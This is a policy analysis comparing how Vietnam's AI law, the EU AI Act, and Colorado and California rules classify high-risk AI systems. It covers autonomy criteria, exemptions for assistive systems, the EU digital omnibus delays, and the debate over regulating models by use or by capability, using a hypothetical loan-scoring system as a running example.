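The Hanoi Times' *Vietnam moves to ban harmful AI systems over safety risks* (2025) reported that the draft the science minister presented on 17 November still defined a fourth level, "unacceptable-risk" systems. The law that the National Assembly passed on 10 December has three levels and a separate list of prohibited acts. Its classification rules no longer include autonomy, learning ability or systemic risk.

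| Stage | Levels | Autonomy | Capacity to spread | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft of 6 October 2025 | 4 | Not a criterion | Defined as systemic risk | A condition for some bans |
| Draft of 10 October 2025 | 4 | A criterion | Systemic risk, with technical thresholds to follow | A criterion |
| Law of 10 December 2025 | 3 | Not a criterion | Not a criterion | A criterion |
| Criteria announced in March 2026 | 3 | A criterion | In part, as wide-reaching consequences | A criterion |
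| Decree 142, April 2026 | 3 | Part of the impact criterion | In part, as links to critical infrastructure | A criterion |
| High-risk list, June 2026 | Covers only the high level | A condition in 33 of 46 entries | Not a general condition | A number in a few entries |

Autonomy most likely disappeared because the legislature wanted a short framework law. Article 9 leaves the details to the government, which soon restored autonomy. In March 2026, VietnamPlus reported that the degree of automation and the extent of human control together formed one of five criteria for the high-risk list. The science minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, described AI as a support tool and said people must keep the final responsibility in critical social matters, a principle that would make autonomy hard to leave out.

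One of the four groups in the March draft of the list covered systems with consequences that are wide-reaching or difficult to remedy, which came close to a category for spread and irreversibility. The final list is arranged by six sectors instead, so a system outside them cannot be included merely because its harm would be hard to undo.

Learning ability has not returned as a criterion, although the law's definition of an AI system still mentions adaptation after deployment. This matters for products that retrain themselves, as the loan system would if it updated its model every month from repayment records. It would learn only from people it had approved, so it would get little evidence that it was misjudging market traders. If the share of the 20,000 creditworthy traders it wrongly refused rose from 15% to 20%, another 1,000 people a year would be denied a loan, even though nobody had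 changed the product. The 10 October draft did not treat such self-adjustment as a significant change if the provider had foreseen and assessed it before launch.

Other changes made the final law less precise. Both October drafts required the criteria to include quantitative elements, but the final law does not. The 10 October draft also let a provider that was unsure of its system's level obtain written confirmation with legal force. Under Article 10 of the final law, in VGP's translation, the provider can ask only for guidance, so a bank that follows the guidance may still have to defend its classification.

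### Criticism of Vietnam's open criteria

In *Novel provisions in the Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Vietnam Law Magazine article, Nong praises the law's risk-based approach but objects that the law gives no specific criteria for placing systems in each category, so sectors and authorities might apply it inconsistently. Nong recommends a public catalogue of high-risk systems, based on objective criteria and reviewed periodically by the government.

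The Shiv's *Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an online guide to the law, makes a similar complaint about how the law would be applied. It notes that there are no risk criteria or technical guidance, and nothing that sets out which documents a provider must file or how authorities would check them. It also finds no practical rules for human oversight, such as how much control a person must have at a minimum or when a case must go to someone senior.

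The complaint about criteria goes too far if taken literally, because Article 9(2) names some, although without thresholds. Later rules addressed part of the criticism. Decree 142 described the criteria more fully and set out the contents of the dossier, and the Prime Minister's list made it much easier to predict which systems would be classified as high-risk. But many entries on the list depend on whether there is what Tilleke & Gibbins calls "meaningful human review", and it is still unsettled what makes a review meaningful.

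Nong criticises the law most sharply for giving people no right to have an algorithmic decision explained, to object to an automated one or to ask for a human review. Both October drafts would have let someone affected by a high-risk system ask for a reasonable explanation of the input data, how the system processed it and the basis for the result. That would probably have helped a refused market trader more than a better definition of "impact on human rights". The final list of prohibited acts also omits the 10 October draft's explicit ban on social scoring, in which officials or companies rate people's trustworthiness and then treat them badly in unrelated matters.

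The Shiv also cautions against broad terms, observing that in Vietnamese law, national interests, public order and cultural values often give authorities flexible grounds to intervene. This adds to the concern about the vagueness of "social safety", which the final law does not define.

### The exemption for systems that only assist

Many laws are less strict about AI systems that help a person decide than about those that decide alone. Each legislature has to define how much a system can contribute to a decision before the stricter rules apply, and this has become the most heavily negotiated question about autonomy.

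#### The EU

The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 classified every system with a use on the high-risk list as high-risk, with no exemption for one that only sorted files for a judge. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, proposed to exempt systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision and therefore unlikely to cause a significant risk. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed that a listed system be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider that wanted to opt out would have to notify an authority, which would have three months to object.

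Article 6(3) of the final Act combines the two ideas without the advance check. A listed system escapes the high-risk level if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. This can apply in four situations, for which the Act's recitals give examples:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate applications.
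- It improves work that a person has already completed, for instance by polishing the language of a document.
- It detects departures from earlier decision patterns, such as a teacher's unusual marks, without replacing the human judgement.
- It does preparatory work, such as translating or indexing files.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning, show it to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database.

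Industry associations supported this kind of filter because the list describes whole areas of work. Without it, a program that converts CVs to a standard format could face the same duties as one that rejects candidates. Companies also argued that the cost of these duties would discourage useful tools and that authorities would receive more files than they could read. appliedAI could not classify 42 of the 106 systems it reviewed, which lends this some support.

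More than 100 civil society organisations, including the digital rights network EDRi and Access Now, asked legislators in September 2023 to remove the exemption. Their main objection was that the company with the most to gain would decide whether the strict rules applied to it. According to press reports, the Parliament's own lawyers also warned that the proposed wording would create legal uncertainty. The final negotiations produced a ban on exempting profiling, which met part of this objection. It closed the exemption to most tools that score individuals, including the loan system.

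The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but it missed that date and later put a draft out for consultation. The draft gives examples, but a provider still has to judge what "materially" means for its own product.

#### Colorado

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI in May 2024. It covered systems that made, or were a "substantial factor" in making, consequential decisions about matters such as loans, jobs, housing or health care. An output was a substantial factor if it helped make the decision and could change the result. A recommendation to a loan officer would normally have qualified, even if the officer often disagreed with it.

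Governor Jared Polis of Colorado signed the state's AI law with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. Technology companies and start-ups said it would burden ordinary business software and small firms. Consumer advocates wanted fewer exemptions. The legislature postponed the start date from February to June 2026, then replaced the law in May 2026, before it took effect.

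The replacement, SB 26-189, is due to apply from January 2027 and covers automated tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision. Roughly, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, whereas under the earlier law it was enough that the output could affect it. A bank could therefore argue that the law no longer covers a score its officers disregard, though it would need logs to prove they did so. Legislators also removed the general duty of care and the impact assessments. The new law relies more on telling people about the tool, explaining adverse decisions and offering human review.

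The two versions require different evidence. A regulator can judge from the product's design whether an output is capable of altering a decision. Showing that it did alter decisions requires comparing what officers decided with what they would have decided without the score. The blind test described under autonomy can do this, but few companies run one voluntarily.

#### California

California's privacy agency narrowed its test even more. Its draft rules of November 2024 covered technology that replaced human decision-making or "substantially facilitated" it, which included using an output as a key factor in a person's decision. Business groups objected to the cost and said the agency was exceeding its powers, and Governor Gavin Newsom urged it to limit the rules. In May 2025 the agency dropped "substantially facilitated" from the test.

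The final rules, which the state approved in September 2025, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the rules on such decisions.

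Labour and privacy groups opposed the narrowing because it lets a business avoid the rules by adding a reviewer. The definition of involvement partly addresses this, since an officer who approves refusals without reading them does not meet it. But it does not require anyone to show that reviewers catch mistakes. Professionals like those in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, who followed discriminatory advice as often as fair advice, could satisfy all three of California's conditions.

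California's civil rights regulations on automated tools in employment, in force since October 2025, apply a broader test than the state privacy agency's rules on automated decisions. They cover systems that make decisions or facilitate human ones, so an employer's ranking tool can fall under the employment rules but outside the privacy agency's.

#### One loan system under five tests

The loan example shows how much a system's risk level depends on the wording of the law. The table compares three ways the bank could use the loan system. For Vietnam, it covers loans above the State Bank's threshold, and for the two US states, it leaves out special treatment of banks.

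| Test | Decides alone | Officers study each case | Officers approve unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam's list | High-risk | Not listed | Depends on what "independently approves" means |
| EU, Article 6(3) | High-risk, because it profiles people | High-risk | High-risk |
| Colorado, 2024 law | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Colorado, 2026 law | Covered | Covered if the score affects outcomes | Covered |
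| California, privacy rules | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

All the tests cover the fully automatic version. They differ on the middle column, where a person actually looks at the file, which is also the arrangement companies are most likely to claim they have.

The exemption is easiest to defend for work that does not involve the merits of a case. Translating a payslip or spotting a duplicate application can go wrong, but the person who reads the file can usually see the mistake. A recommendation to refuse is different because it gives the officer an answer before the work begins. A legislature that wants to exempt recommendations could reasonably require results from a planted-error test, though none of the five tests does so.

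### What the EU's digital omnibus changed

In November 2025, before the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems had begun to apply, the European Commission proposed amending the Act in a package called the digital omnibus. Two of the proposals directly concerned high-risk systems.

The first was a delay to the duties for listed uses, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late. The Commission wanted the duties to start only once such support was available, with final dates on which they would start regardless. The Council and the Parliament preferred certainty, and their political agreement of May 2026 set fixed dates.

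| High-risk systems | Original start | Start under the May agreement | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses on the high-risk list, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the earlier deadline, so a European bank that uses the loan system has 16 more months before the high-risk rules apply. At 6,000 wrongful refusals a year, the system would refuse about 8,000 creditworthy people in that time. Data protection and anti-discrimination law would still apply to their cases.

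The Commission's other proposal would have ended registration for providers that use the exemption in Article 6(3). They would still have had to document their reasoning, but outsiders would not have known which companies had used the exemption. The Commission said this would reduce paperwork for systems that are, by definition, not high-risk. The EU's data protection authorities advised against it in January 2026 because it would weaken accountability, and civil society groups also opposed it. The Council and the Parliament kept the duty to register in their agreement.

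Registration takes only a short form, and it lets an authority, journalist or competitor ask why a particular product is exempt. Without a register, an inspector who wanted to check the exemption would first have to guess who had claimed it. Vietnam has this problem with low-risk systems, because their providers do not notify anyone.

### Rating uses or rating capabilities

The dispute over spread is mostly about models. If risk depends only on use, a model has no risk level until somebody builds it into a product, but if capability also counts, the developer may have duties because of what anyone could do with the model.

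The Commission's 2021 proposal dealt almost entirely with uses of AI. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the Parliament added duties for the developers of foundation models, the large models that others build products on. France, Germany and Italy resisted, arguing in a joint paper in November 2023 that the risk lies in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself. They proposed codes of conduct for model developers instead of binding rules. France and Germany each had a promising developer at the time, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which may have influenced their position.

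IBM has long argued for regulating the uses of AI, as its chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, told the US Senate in 2023. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. On this view, lawmakers should regulate bombs, not motor manufacturers, because a manufacturer cannot foresee every product that will contain its motor and could prevent the worst uses only by restricting all of them.

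Supporters of capability rules reply that a declared use is a poor guide to what people will do with a general-purpose model. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, gives three reasons for regulating the most capable models directly:

- Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release.
- Developers find it hard to prevent misuse once a model is in service.
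- Models can spread quickly, through theft or open release, to people who ignore the rules.

Some of the paper's contributors worked for leading AI companies, which can more easily afford to comply with safety rules than small competitors. But independent scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, have also called for stricter requirements for more capable models.

California has taken both sides on whether to regulate AI models by size or by use. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that it would apply strict standards to large models even for basic functions, whether or not they were used in high-risk settings. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which applies to developers of very large models however their customers use them. It mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious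 incidents, so he may have objected less to regulating models by size than to the duties SB 1047 imposed.

The EU settled on both approaches. It rates systems by use and has separate duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which it identifies partly through a compute threshold. Vietnam's 10 October draft would have done much the same. Under its Article 22, a general-purpose model posed systemic risk in any of three cases:

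- It had high-impact capabilities that significantly affected many systems, economic and social sectors, or users on a large scale.
- Its size, computing capacity or range of applications exceeded a technical threshold set by the government.
- A national AI committee designated it on qualitative grounds.

The developer would have had to run adversarial tests, in which people try to make the model fail, and report serious incidents. It could also have argued on technical grounds that its model posed no systemic risk. The final law's risk classification has no such category.

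Which approach works better depends on who can prevent the harm. The loan system treats market traders unequally because of the bank's data, cut-off score and staffing. Another lender could use the same model without this problem, so an inspector would learn almost nothing from rating the model. In an attack on a hospital network, by contrast, the attacker does not file a dossier or declare a purpose, and the hospital may have no AI system to rate. The developer is then the only company in the chain that could have tested the model and restricted access before release.

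Capability ratings also go out of date faster than a list of uses. The UK AI Security Institute's tests on simulated company networks showed that the capabilities of the newest models may change within months, so a regulator would have to revise such ratings often. A use such as credit scoring stays on the list whichever model performs it.

Defenders of use-based rules are right that a harmless product, such as a grammar checker, does not need a conformity assessment just because its model is very capable. That is a reason not to raise the product's risk level, but the model's developer may still need duties of its own. The EU rates the product and the model separately, which avoids burdening the company that sells the grammar checker while still requiring somebody to test the model.
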